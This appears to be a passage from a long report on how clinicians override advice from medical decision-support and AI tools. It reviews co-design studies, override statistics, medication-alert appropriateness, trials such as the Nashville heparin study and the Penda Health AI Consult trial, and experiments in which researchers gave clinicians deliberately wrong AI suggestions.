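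Interviews bring out reasons an observer can't see. If a doctor describes the last alert she ignored, the developers may learn of a reason to add to the menu of override reasons, or learn that she worries about being sued. Her predictions about a new system are less reliable, since people often misjudge how they will use software they haven't tried.

In a workshop, several clinicians can work through the same patients. Each writes down what she would do, then sees the system's proposed advice and says whether she would override it. Where they disagree, the system may need a setting or the group may need better evidence. Real cases seem to work better than invented ones, at least for some decisions. Parsons and colleagues describe a study in which made-up patients met with "long, awkward silence". Rank can distort a discussion, because a nurse may not contradict a consultant in front of colleagues.

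Prototype tests show whether people can understand and use the controls. In *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services*, Clausen, Pant and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to think aloud while using IDDEAS, a Norwegian prototype. One clinician couldn't tell whether a box on the screen contained the system's recommendation or the clinician's own answer, a distinction clinicians need to make before they can sensibly override a recommendation.

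The next step is a silent run, in which the system processes live patient data but staff do not see its output. Developers can count how many alerts each threshold would produce and how often an input is missing. If a threshold of 10 percent would produce 40 alerts a day on a ward and a threshold of 20 percent only 12, the nurses can say how many they could handle, and the doctors can check which patients the higher threshold would miss. The doctors can also review the cases in which the system would have contradicted them. A silent run produces no overrides, because staff see no advice to reject. It also works only with data the clinic already collects.

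Clinicians start using overrides when a few clinics pilot the system with real patients, supervised by someone who can intervene or switch it off. The pilot shows whether the list of override reasons covers what clinicians want to say, and whether they can make an exception without delaying treatment. It is a poor way to find rare harms. If an error harms one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 100 patients has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

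### How much influence clinicians have had

*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies in which clinical staff helped develop or test such systems. Physicians took part in nearly all of them and nurses in many, but therapists only occasionally. Most projects involved clinicians in individual phases, usually design or evaluation, and few involved them throughout. Only eight studies explicitly described their approach as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. In several, participation consisted mainly of interviews, focus groups or usability tests.

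Rambach and colleagues cite six studies in which clinicians helped to identify variables for training the model. This influence is substantial because it can determine whether a system takes account of something at all. They also cite nine studies in which clinicians' participation exposed mismatches between technical assumptions and clinical reasoning and helped to turn them into design changes, some of them to the system's logic. Developers mostly kept control of the model's design. Rambach and colleagues give no total for how often clinicians' input changed the system. Clinicians may have changed more than these counts suggest, because many publications give little detail about how clinicians took part and what resulted.

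Nurses' smaller role in development affects what information a system can use. Rambach and colleagues point out that nurses notice small changes in behaviour and daily functioning that hospital records may not capture in a usable form. Columbia's Concern model uses the pattern of nurses' checks as a warning sign, which a team of only doctors might never have thought to include.

### A worked case: asthma reviews

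*Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (Morton, Santillo and colleagues, 2025) studied a system for asthma reviews in British general practice. The patient breathes into a device that measures nitric oxide, which is high when the airways are inflamed. The clinician enters the result, the patient's symptom score and whether the asthma has flared up in the past year, then answers some further questions. The system might recommend raising the dose of inhaled steroid, or stopping a drug that the patient may no longer need. Its recommendations come from rules that leading asthma clinicians agreed at consensus meetings, rather than from a learned model.

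The researchers carried out 23 interviews. In 16, clinicians thought aloud while they worked through the training or tried the system with invented patients. The other seven took place after staff at six practices had used the system with real patients, in four or five reviews each. A silent run would have been difficult because general practices did not routinely use the breath test to monitor asthma.

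Clinicians liked having help choosing between treatments, but they wanted to keep control. One lead practice nurse, who had only seen a demonstration, found it "interesting being told what to do by a tool" and thought deciding what to do was her own job. The staff who used the system with patients treated its recommendations as suggestions and sometimes rejected them. One research nurse did not know what to do when she disagreed with the system, and wanted somewhere to record her disagreement.

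One clinician rejected advice to increase a patient's medication because the patient reported well-controlled symptoms, and concluded that the breath test must be wrong. The test can give false results, but it is useful partly because it can detect inflammation in people who feel well. The system had already taken the symptoms into account. Repeating the test would have been better than dismissing it.

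In the second half of 2021, an asthma nurse kept some patients on treatment that the system suggested reducing, because the pandemic was continuing and nobody knew how bad the flu season would be. The nurse planned to consider a reduction the following spring. The system had no information about the pandemic, the flu season or the nurse's plan.

Morton and colleagues responded by adding a free-text box for recording why the clinician and patient had decided against a recommendation. They also added the reasoning behind each recommendation, including an explanation for patients who feel well but have a worrying test result, and material to help clinicians discuss the advice with patients. They acknowledge that stressing the freedom to choose could lead clinicians to ignore the advice where it is most needed, such as when a patient could manage on less medication. The study did not measure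 whether the changes improved decisions.

The findings could lead to a specification like the one below, which is an invented, untested example and does not come from Morton and colleagues.

| Decision | Sample specification |
|---|---|
| Intended patients | People with diagnosed asthma at a planned review in general practice |
| Silence | No treatment advice without a breath-test result from this review, or during an asthma attack; the screen states why |
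| Adjustable settings | The clinician can postpone a reduction in medication by up to six months, but cannot change the cut-off values for the breath test |
| Default | The advice appears with its reasons, and treatment stays the same until a clinician changes it |
| Acceptable override reasons | The patient declines; infection risk is high; the test result is doubtful and the clinician has arranged a repeat; another illness explains the symptoms; another reason in free text |
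| Who may override | Whoever conducts the review can decline the advice; only a prescriber can order a different drug |
| What happens next | The reason goes into the patient's record, and the clinician sets a date for the next check |

The six-month limit would allow the nurse's plan to wait until spring, but would keep a postponement from becoming permanent unnoticed. The list of reasons omits "symptoms well controlled" because the system has already counted it. That choice is open to dispute. Clinicians could still type it in the free-text box, so they would face a soft stop, but some would resent the hint that their reason isn't good enough. The experts who wrote the rules should be ready to show them evidence that the test predicts attacks in patients who feel well.

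### Two other systems

Clinicians' concerns can differ greatly between systems. For *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, d'Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025) showed 15 prescribers in England (ten GPs or GP trainees, three nurses and two pharmacists) a mock-up of OPTIMAL. This tool, still under development, applies machine learning to GP records to predict how different drugs will affect a patient with several long-term illnesses. The prescribers discussed a fictional patient with depression as well as diabetes, obesity, heart disease and high blood pressure.

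Almost all the prescribers put their own judgement before the OPTIMAL tool, much as the clinicians in the asthma study did with theirs. But one GP would have struggled to go against the tool, partly because they feared its figures would help a patient sue, and another wondered whether doctors might be liable for not using it. A box for override reasons would not remove these fears, and the record it creates could increase them. None of the prescribers had used OPTIMAL with a patient, so their worries might ease with practice, as the worry about taking orders seemed to in the asthma study, though fear of a lawsuit may well last longer.

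Participants also worried about advice that contradicts clinical guidelines. One GP doubted that anyone could consult both the tool and the guidelines in a ten-minute appointment, and expected to have to choose between them. Another pointed out that the tool had no built-in check against guidelines, so it might favour a drug that was unsafe for the patient. Developers could address this by excluding unsafe drugs before the software compares the rest, and by displaying the guideline next to the predictions, as some participants suggested.

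The clinicians who tested IDDEAS wanted control at an earlier stage. Clausen and colleagues invited 208 Norwegian psychologists and psychiatrists, and 68 took part. They used the prototype on fictional patients, answering yes-or-no questions based on a guideline for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers analysed the think-aloud sessions of the first 20 participants in detail and listed 12 problems and 17 proposed changes.

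Clinicians complained most often about having to go through the entire series of questions. They often did not know an answer yet and wanted an "I do not know" option. Without it, they have to guess, and the system treats the guess as a fact. Several also wanted to choose the guideline themselves, because seeing the one for ADHD straight away could bias them towards that diagnosis.

An override at the end would do little about either problem, because by then the clinician has already entered the guess and may have spent the whole assessment thinking about ADHD. IDDEAS therefore needs controls over the inputs and over which condition it assesses for, whereas staff using the asthma system mainly needed a way to handle a finished recommendation they disagreed with. An "I do not know" answer would also help the system detect when it has too little information to give advice.

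### Whose wishes count

Clinicians often disagree, so consulting more of them does not necessarily produce a better specification. Parsons and colleagues describe an intensive-care study in which clinicians used the same tool in very different ways. If half a department wants an alert threshold of 10 percent and the other half wants 20, setting it at 15 may suit neither group.

When clinicians disagree about how a system should work, whether to make it adjustable depends on why they disagree. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a breath test is reliable in people who feel well, they need evidence, because an adjustable cut-off would let each of them keep their opinion. A setting makes more sense if they disagree because their clinics have different patients or staffing, or because their patients want different things.

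The clinicians who take part are also unlikely to be typical. Clausen and colleagues warn that their volunteers may already have had an interest in decision support. Thirteen of the 15 OPTIMAL prescribers had taken part in an earlier interview study about AI in healthcare. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and 18 did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. Clinicians who are too busy for an interview presumably also have little time for an extra screen, so a system designed without them may have too many settings.

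Paying clinicians for their time would help, but Rambach and colleagues cite only five studies that reported payment or protected time. Supervised use is another check if everyone on a ward takes part, including those who did not respond to a workshop invitation.

Consultation can also be token. Rambach and colleagues warn that developers may use clinicians' feedback to justify decisions they have already made. Late consultation is one sign of this, since comments on a finished screen rarely change what a model predicts. The asthma team did better because it revised the system after each batch of four or five think-aloud interviews and could show the new version to the next batch of interviewees. Unless the law gives them a say, as it does for staff committees in some countries, clinicians depend on the developer's goodwill. They could at least ask the developer to publish each request, what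 it did in response, and why. Clausen and colleagues have published a list of requests, but without the responses.

A developer that listens to clinicians may still leave out patients. One GP in the OPTIMAL study thought many patients don't want so much information or involvement. One of the nurse and pharmacist prescribers would not have shown patients their predicted risk of death, for fear of frightening them. Several GPs said shared decision making can in practice mean persuading the patient to agree. If these clinicians alone had written the specification, it might have hidden figures that some patients would want to see.

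OPTIMAL had an advisory group of nine people who lived with several long-term conditions or cared for someone who did. The group helped develop the fictional case and the mock-up. Patients also worked on the wording of the asthma recommendations.

### The cost of each added setting

Developers have to test every setting, alone and in combination with the others. A system with seven settings of three positions each has 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. Some may produce unintended advice, as when excluding one antidepressant reversed the order of two others.

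A computer can run all 2,187 combinations of settings on stored patient cases and check rules that must always hold, such as never recommending propranolol to someone with recorded asthma. Limiting each setting to two positions would cut the number of combinations to 128. Developers of a learned model would have to repeat the check after each retraining.

Tests with people require far more resources. PETRUSHKA's trial had 540 patients. Dividing them among all eight combinations of three on-off settings would have left about 68 patients per combination, enough to detect only large differences. Comparing everyone who had a given setting on with everyone who had it off, whatever their other settings, would use the patients more efficiently. But that gives a clear answer only if the settings don't interact much, and settings that feed into the same ranking often do.

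Adjustable settings also make problems harder to trace. If a hospital's results get worse, the cause could be the model, a change in its patients or a change to a threshold. The software should therefore record the settings used for each recommendation.

Given these drawbacks, a clinician who asks for a new setting should be able to name two patients, or two clinics, that need it set differently. For example, the bus driver and a retired man who doesn't mind feeling drowsy would justify a setting for sedation. A disagreement between two doctors about whether propranolol prevents migraines isn't a reason to add a setting for its effectiveness.

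## Whether overrides improve or worsen care

Doctors and nurses will reject some of a medical AI system's advice, however carefully clinicians and developers specify the system. Whether these overrides help patients depends on how often the advice is wrong and how well clinicians can tell when it is.

### When overrides help

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 100 recommendations and ten of them are wrong. Clinicians override 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. They correct six mistakes but replace nine of the 90 right recommendations with wrong decisions. This leaves 13 wrong decisions, three more than if the clinicians had always followed the software.

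These clinicians are six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but their overrides still do more harm than good because right recommendations are nine times as common. If they overrode only 5 percent of the right recommendations, they would turn an average of 4.5 into wrong decisions, and the total number of wrong decisions would fall to 8.5.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that clinicians override, and *s* the share of right ones that they override. Overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions if *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or

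*s* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

With *c* fixed at 60 percent, the limit on *s* falls quickly as the software improves:

| Wrong recommendations in 100 | Mistakes corrected | Right recommendations that clinicians can override before they do net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 15 percent |
| 10 | 6 | 6.7 percent |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 percent |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 percent |

Habits that help with one version of the software can therefore do harm with the next. Clinicians who override 5 percent of right recommendations improve on software that makes ten mistakes in 100. If an update cuts the mistakes to two and the clinicians override as before, they correct 1.2 mistakes but add 4.9 new ones. Patients then get 5.7 wrong decisions, nearly three times as many as the software alone would have made.

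The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If the six corrected mistakes in the first example were on average more than one and a half times as harmful as the nine new ones, the overrides would be a net gain. The calculation also assumes that every override turns a wrong decision into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. But a doctor may replace an unsuitable drug with another unsuitable one, or a good drug with an equally good one.

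### What an override rate leaves out

Clinicians override 15 recommendations in the first example and 10.5 in the second. Neither figure shows whether patients benefited, because the override rate depends on both how often the software is wrong and how well clinicians respond. A rate of 90 percent could come from software that is wrong nine times in ten and clinicians who override only its errors, or from software that is always right and clinicians who dismiss nearly everything.

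Most of the evidence on override rates comes from medication alerts, which are usually rule-based. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues observed prescribers in an English hospital, who overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts.

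The override rate can be a misleading guide to whether overrides are appropriate. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff overrode 97.1 percent of warnings about drugs and kidney function, and Poly and colleagues report that reviewers judged 87.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. Staff overrode only 2.3 percent of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older people, but reviewers judged just 14.3 percent of those overrides appropriate. The 14.3 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 21 overrides.

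### Which overrides reviewers judged appropriate

In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides to be appropriate, using separate criteria for each type of alert.

Two Boston studies show that whether overrides are appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In the first, which covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011, doctors overrode 52.6 percent of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53 percent of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff there overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60 percent of the overrides were appropriate.

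| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92 percent | 96.5 percent |
| Duplicate drug | 82 percent | 98 percent |
| Drug not on the approved list | 57 percent | 82.5 percent |
| Patient's age | 39 percent | 26.4 percent |
| Kidney function | 12 percent | 2.2 percent |

Livernois's trade-press report, *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, applies a figure from the inpatient study to overrides in general, but Nanji and colleagues gave that figure only for certain categories. Overall, about 40 percent of overrides in the study were inappropriate, and an inappropriate override doesn't necessarily harm the patient.

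If 60 percent of overrides are right, and a right override helps as much as a wrong one harms, patients do better overall than if staff had followed every alert. But an override is usually called "appropriate" if it was reasonable, even when following the alert might have been reasonable too, so some appropriate overrides didn't benefit the patient. For kidney alerts, so few overrides in both studies were appropriate that following every alert would almost certainly have been better.

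Kidney alerts also show that a change of software can raise the share of overrides that are appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors treating Boston outpatients over the same years overrode 78.2 percent of kidney alerts, and that only 29.4 percent of the 289 overrides reviewed were appropriate. In the Brigham's intensive care units, the appropriate share was 27 percent for 2009 to 2011 but 87.5 percent for 2016 and 2017. In May 2015, the hospital had replaced its own record system, whose alerts staff had refined for years, with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides reviewed after the change were of alerts about electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not given and which the researchers considered clinically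 insignificant.

The pattern continued outside intensive care. AHRQ PSNet's *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (2021), a US government summary of a later study, reports that nearly all kidney alerts over a full year were inappropriate and that staff overrode every one. Doctors had previously been wrong to dismiss most kidney alerts, so the fact that they were mostly right here doesn't necessarily mean their judgement had improved.

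The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. For drug interactions, Poly and colleagues report a share of 12 percent from the outpatient study. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied interaction alerts in Boston primary care over the same three years and found a share of 68.2 percent. They deliberately sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, which should if anything have lowered the figure. Reviewers within a single study usually agree closely, but they apply the same criteria, so their agreement is weak evidence that another team would judge the same way.

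Slight and colleagues also checked whether doctors did what they had said they would do. One of the menu's reasons for overriding was "will monitor as recommended". This is often a good reason, because many interactions are safe if someone monitors the patient, but the override becomes inappropriate if nobody does. Among the 121 overrides that had passed the first review with this reason, doctors carried out the monitoring in only 43. Counting all reasons, 338 of 496 overrides passed the first review, but the doctor followed through in only 214, or 43 percent of all overrides.

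### Harm after an override

Five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a drug). Poly and colleagues report that all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In the Brigham's intensive care units, there were 16.5 possible or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, about six times the 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

That difference supports the reviewers' criteria, but it is weaker evidence about harm than it looks. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 events as definite. Most of the events were changes on a heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm, and most of those patients presumably never felt anything. The reviewers also considered the patient's earlier heart tracing when judging whether an override was appropriate. Patients who already had an abnormal tracing were more likely to have one later, so this way of judging overrides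 made some of the association almost inevitable.

The researchers also did not compare overridden alerts with accepted ones. They showed that more harm followed bad overrides than good ones, but not whether the patients as a group would have been safer if staff had obeyed every alert. Answering that would require comparing them with people who got the recommended treatment.

### A trial in which clinicians refused most of the advice

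A trial at a children's hospital in Nashville came closer to such a comparison. Children in hospital sometimes develop blood clots in their veins, especially if they have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that predicts these clots could help prevent them.

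The record system randomly assigned 17,838 admissions to the model-guided group or to usual care. The researchers excluded patients already taking drugs to prevent clots and analysed the other 17,427. The model calculated each child's risk of a clot every day. If a child in the model-guided group had a risk of 2.5 percent or more, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) reviewed the record. She then phoned or visited the ward team and, if it seemed safe, recommended heparin to prevent clots. The ward team could refuse. They were answering a colleague and never saw the model's figure, so distrust of a computer is unlikely to be the main reason they refused.

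The haematologists recommended heparin for 287 admissions, and the ward teams started it in 74 (25.8 percent). Some teams that withheld it said the child was about to go home or the central line would probably come out within 24 hours. In other cases, another specialist had advised against heparin. Several teams feared bleeding. Walker and colleagues consider that fear exaggerated, and none of the 74 treated patients had a major bleed, although three had minor ones. With so few patients, however, the true rate of major bleeding could be as high as about 4 percent.

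Some other reasons involve facts the model lacked. Its inputs included whether a child had a central line but not when the ward planned to remove it, which matters because a child whose line comes out the next day has much less to gain from heparin.

Clots occurred in 77 admissions (0.9 percent) in the model-guided group and 58 (0.7 percent) in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Walker and colleagues think the approach failed mainly because teams refused the advice, but their figures suggest that refusals can't be the whole explanation. Only 16 of the 77 clots occurred among the 287 patients for whom a haematologist had recommended heparin. Even if every team had agreed and heparin had prevented all 16, the model-guided group would still have had 61 clots, three more than the usual-care group.

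More of the opportunity was lost before anyone could refuse a recommendation than through refusals. The model flagged 974 admissions in the model-guided group, but the haematologists did not work on the project at weekends or on holidays and reviewed only 490. They judged 203 of those unsuitable for heparin. A hospital with this result might gain more from a weekend rota than from persuading its doctors to override less often.

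### Why followed advice can look harmful

Nine of the 213 patients whose ward teams refused heparin developed a clot (4.2 percent), compared with seven of the 74 whose teams agreed to it (9.5 percent). Taken at face value, these figures would mean that following the advice to give heparin more than doubled the risk of a clot.

A more likely explanation is that the teams followed the advice more often when the child was sicker. Among patients who developed clots, the median peak predicted risk beforehand was 9.0 percent if the team had followed the advice and 7.9 percent if it hadn't. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, which means that the reason for giving a treatment is also a reason to expect a bad outcome.

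An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose heparin halves the risk of a clot. Without it, 100 high-risk children each have a 12 percent risk and 200 lower-risk children each have a 2 percent risk. Doctors follow the advice for 80 of the high-risk children and 20 of the lower-risk children.

| | Children | Expected clots | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors followed the advice | 100 | 4.8 + 0.2 = 5 | 5 percent |
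| Doctors overrode it | 200 | 2.4 + 3.6 = 6 | 3 percent |

In the example, heparin halves every child's risk of a clot, yet the children who received it have a higher rate of clots than those who did not. A comparison among high-risk children alone would show the benefit, because 6 percent of those treated would have a clot, compared with 12 percent of those untreated.

Walker and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting for predicted risk, and then found no clear difference between the groups. But the adjusted estimate for children who got heparin was compatible with odds of a clot anywhere from more than a third lower than under usual care to more than three times as high. The adjustment also accounts only for what the model measures, so it would not correct for cases where a doctor agreed to heparin because a child looked worse than her measurements indicated.

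The distortion can also make overrides look worse than they are. Doctors may depart from standard advice mainly for patients with several illnesses or a history of bad reactions. Those patients would have more complications whatever the doctor did, but in a simple comparison the override would appear to be the cause.

### Following and departing from dosing advice

Dosing should be a good test of whether overrides improve or worsen care, because doctors make the same kind of decision many times and a blood test soon shows the result. Warfarin is the usual example. Doctors adjust the dose to keep the INR, a measure of clotting, between 2 and 3, because too little warfarin leaves the patient at risk of a stroke and too much can cause bleeding.

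Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, trained a reinforcement-learning model on 22,502 patients from three drug trials. They then used data from 5,730 patients in a fourth trial to calculate how closely each treatment centre's doses had matched what the model would have advised. Each 10 percent increase in agreement went with a 6.78 percent improvement in the time patients spent in the target range and an 11 percent lower rate of strokes, other dangerous clots and major bleeds, though the margin of error for the 11 percent figure included no difference.

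Comparing whole centres avoids part of the problem with sicker patients. A doctor may depart from the usual dose for her most unstable patients, but the centre's average includes everyone she treats. Centres that dose consistently may still differ in other ways that improve care, such as phoning patients who miss a blood test. Petch and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics of patients, centres and countries, but could not measure every such difference.

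These doctors chose doses that agreed or disagreed with the model's advice without seeing it, so none of them overrode it. A doctor who sees a recommendation and rejects it may have a better reason than one who never considered that dose. The centre averages also can't identify the few departures that were right for a particular patient. If consistency is what helps, a hospital could get most of it from a printed table, because a short set of rules based on the INR did almost as well as the learned model. Each 10 percent increase in agreement with the rules was associated with a 6.10 percent improvement in time in range and a 10 percent lower rate of events.

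An older Danish trial, *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* (Rasmussen, Corell and colleagues, 2012), randomised 54 patients to one of two dosing algorithms or to physicians without computer assistance. The algorithms brought patients into range sooner, after a median of eight days instead of 14, but over the whole study patients in all three groups spent about half their time in range. With physicians, the median patient spent 7 percent of the time above the range, where bleeding is more likely, compared with 13 and 23 percent with the algorithms. The trial was far too small to compare strokes or bleeds, and it did not test what happens when a physician overrules the computer.

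Studies of dosing advice from machine learning have so far shown more about how doctors decide than about how patients fare. In Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians set radiotherapy doses for past patients with lung or liver cancer, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could revise their choice. They changed 57 percent of their lung cancer decisions and 47 percent of their liver cancer decisions, mostly in the direction the AI had recommended, and they agreed with one another more afterwards. No patient received the revised doses, so the study can't show whether the changes were improvements or whether the clinicians who kept their original doses were right.

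Some evidence suggests that clinicians' disagreement with software contains useful information. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues (2022) built a model to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model was more accurate than medical experts, but combining the two was more accurate than either alone. However, a formula set the weight given to the experts' opinions, so the result, like that of Meehl's social-work study, supports using clinicians' judgement as an input more than it supports overrides.

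### Trials of AI advice that clinicians could reject

The best recent evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its record system once included decision trees that gave reminders about common conditions, but these rules could not cover the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early language-model assistant. It learned that the assistant should intervene only at key points, so that clinicians would not get alert fatigue, and that Penda had to work with clinicians to get them to use the feedback.

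AI Consult uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. This was a quality-improvement study, and fewer errors do not always mean healthier patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to use the record system with or without AI Consult. According to epocrates, the tool compared each note with national guidelines and showed a green, yellow or red alert. Patients never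 saw it, and clinicians decided which suggestions to adopt.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool seems to have improved a clinician's decision. The clinician, Njeri, said she would normally have sent the child home, but the tool prompted her to look again. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

Across the trial, reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans in the AI group. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 percent of cases with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

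Because these outcomes were so rare, the trial could have missed a meaningful benefit or harm. If we assume equally sized groups and independent patients, the true difference is roughly between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI and 0.8 more. The real uncertainty is larger because each clinician treated many patients. Most primary care patients also recover within two weeks even if their plan was imperfect, and a missed chronic illness might take years to cause harm. The better ratings may partly reflect better notes, since a plan is easier to approve if the clinician has written down the reasons for it.

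The trial provides even less evidence about overrides. The AI group included patients whose clinicians took the advice and patients whose clinicians ignored it, and the 2.2 percent figure covers both. The advice may have done little good. It may have been good, but clinicians rejected it for the patients who needed it most. Or clinicians may have accepted bad suggestions along with good ones, and the effects cancelled out. Comparing patients whose clinicians acted on a red alert with patients whose clinicians didn't would not show which explanation is right, because clinicians may have ignored the alert mainly in mild cases or mainly in complicated ones.

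The trial of the antidepressant tool PETRUSHKA has the same limitation, although patients treated using the tool did better than those in usual care. Both trials compared having the software with not having it. To learn whether overrides help, researchers have to give everyone the software and vary what happens when a clinician disagrees with it. The Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop varied this, but only for one drug interaction, and it measured orders rather than bleeds.

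### A trial that would decide the question

Researchers could randomise the cases where the doctor and the software disagree. For each patient, the doctor would record her plan before seeing the software's advice. If the two agreed, she would go ahead. If they differed, a random draw would decide whether the patient got the doctor's plan or the software's, and the researchers would follow both groups long enough to see the outcomes that matter.

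No ethics committee would allow this for every disagreement. The patient would have to consent, and both plans would have to fall within accepted practice. The doctor would also have to be able to withdraw a patient by naming a decisive fact that the software lacked, such as the bus driver's asthma if it recommended propranolol. The trial would therefore test the overrides that people argue about, in which a doctor disagrees on general grounds or has a feeling she can't explain. Independent reviewers could check whether the facts given for withdrawals were true and whether doctors had withdrawn patients to avoid the draw.

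*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to judge the plans sooner. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. A physician who has seen the patient can notice things that reviewers working only from the notes would miss.

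The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of patients do badly under one plan and 8 percent under the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,200 disagreements in each group. If doctor and software disagree about one patient in five, and nobody withdraws, they would have to enrol about 32,000 patients. This is feasible for common decisions. The Nashville researchers had little outside funding, but they randomised nearly 18,000 admissions at one hospital in 15 months because the record system did it automatically.

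If patients did better on the software's plan, the hospital would have good reason to require anyone overriding that kind of recommendation to first name a fact that justifies it. If they did better on the doctor's plan, the hospital should protect even her unexplained overrides, and the developer should try to find out what she was noticing. If there was no difference, the hospital could let the patient choose.

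## What keeps clinicians from overriding wrong advice

To override wrong advice, clinicians have to notice that it is wrong and be willing to act on their doubt. A "reject" button does not help with either. Researchers can test whether clinicians notice by inserting wrong answers into the software's advice and counting how many clinicians follow them.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of this kind in *Trust or Verify?*. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly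 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but wrong advice evidently still affected them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. It also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may come from how much the correct advice helped.

Two other studies made the same comparison. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism with software that was sometimes mistaken.

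| Clinicians | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5 percent | 40.0 percent |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table doesn't include their accuracy without advice, so it overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

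*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, avoided this problem by recording each reader's answer before showing any AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall and by 13.0 points among students. On these figures, average accuracy would rise even if the software were wrong half the time, but some patients would still be misdiagnosed because their reader abandoned a correct answer.

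Harm can also look rare because the software is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error. Those 12 are 0.2 percent of all AI-assisted readings, but 10 percent of the ones in which the software was wrong.

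### Explanations, citations and experience

The evidence that explaining the software's recommendations helps doctors spot bad reasoning is disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Health Education England gives one reason such explanations can fail. A heat map on a chest X-ray is meant to show what led the software to report a collapsed lung, but some maps highlight the same regions for most patients, whether or not the lung has collapsed. Seeing a sensible region highlighted therefore doesn't help the doctor tell whether the software is right about a particular patient.

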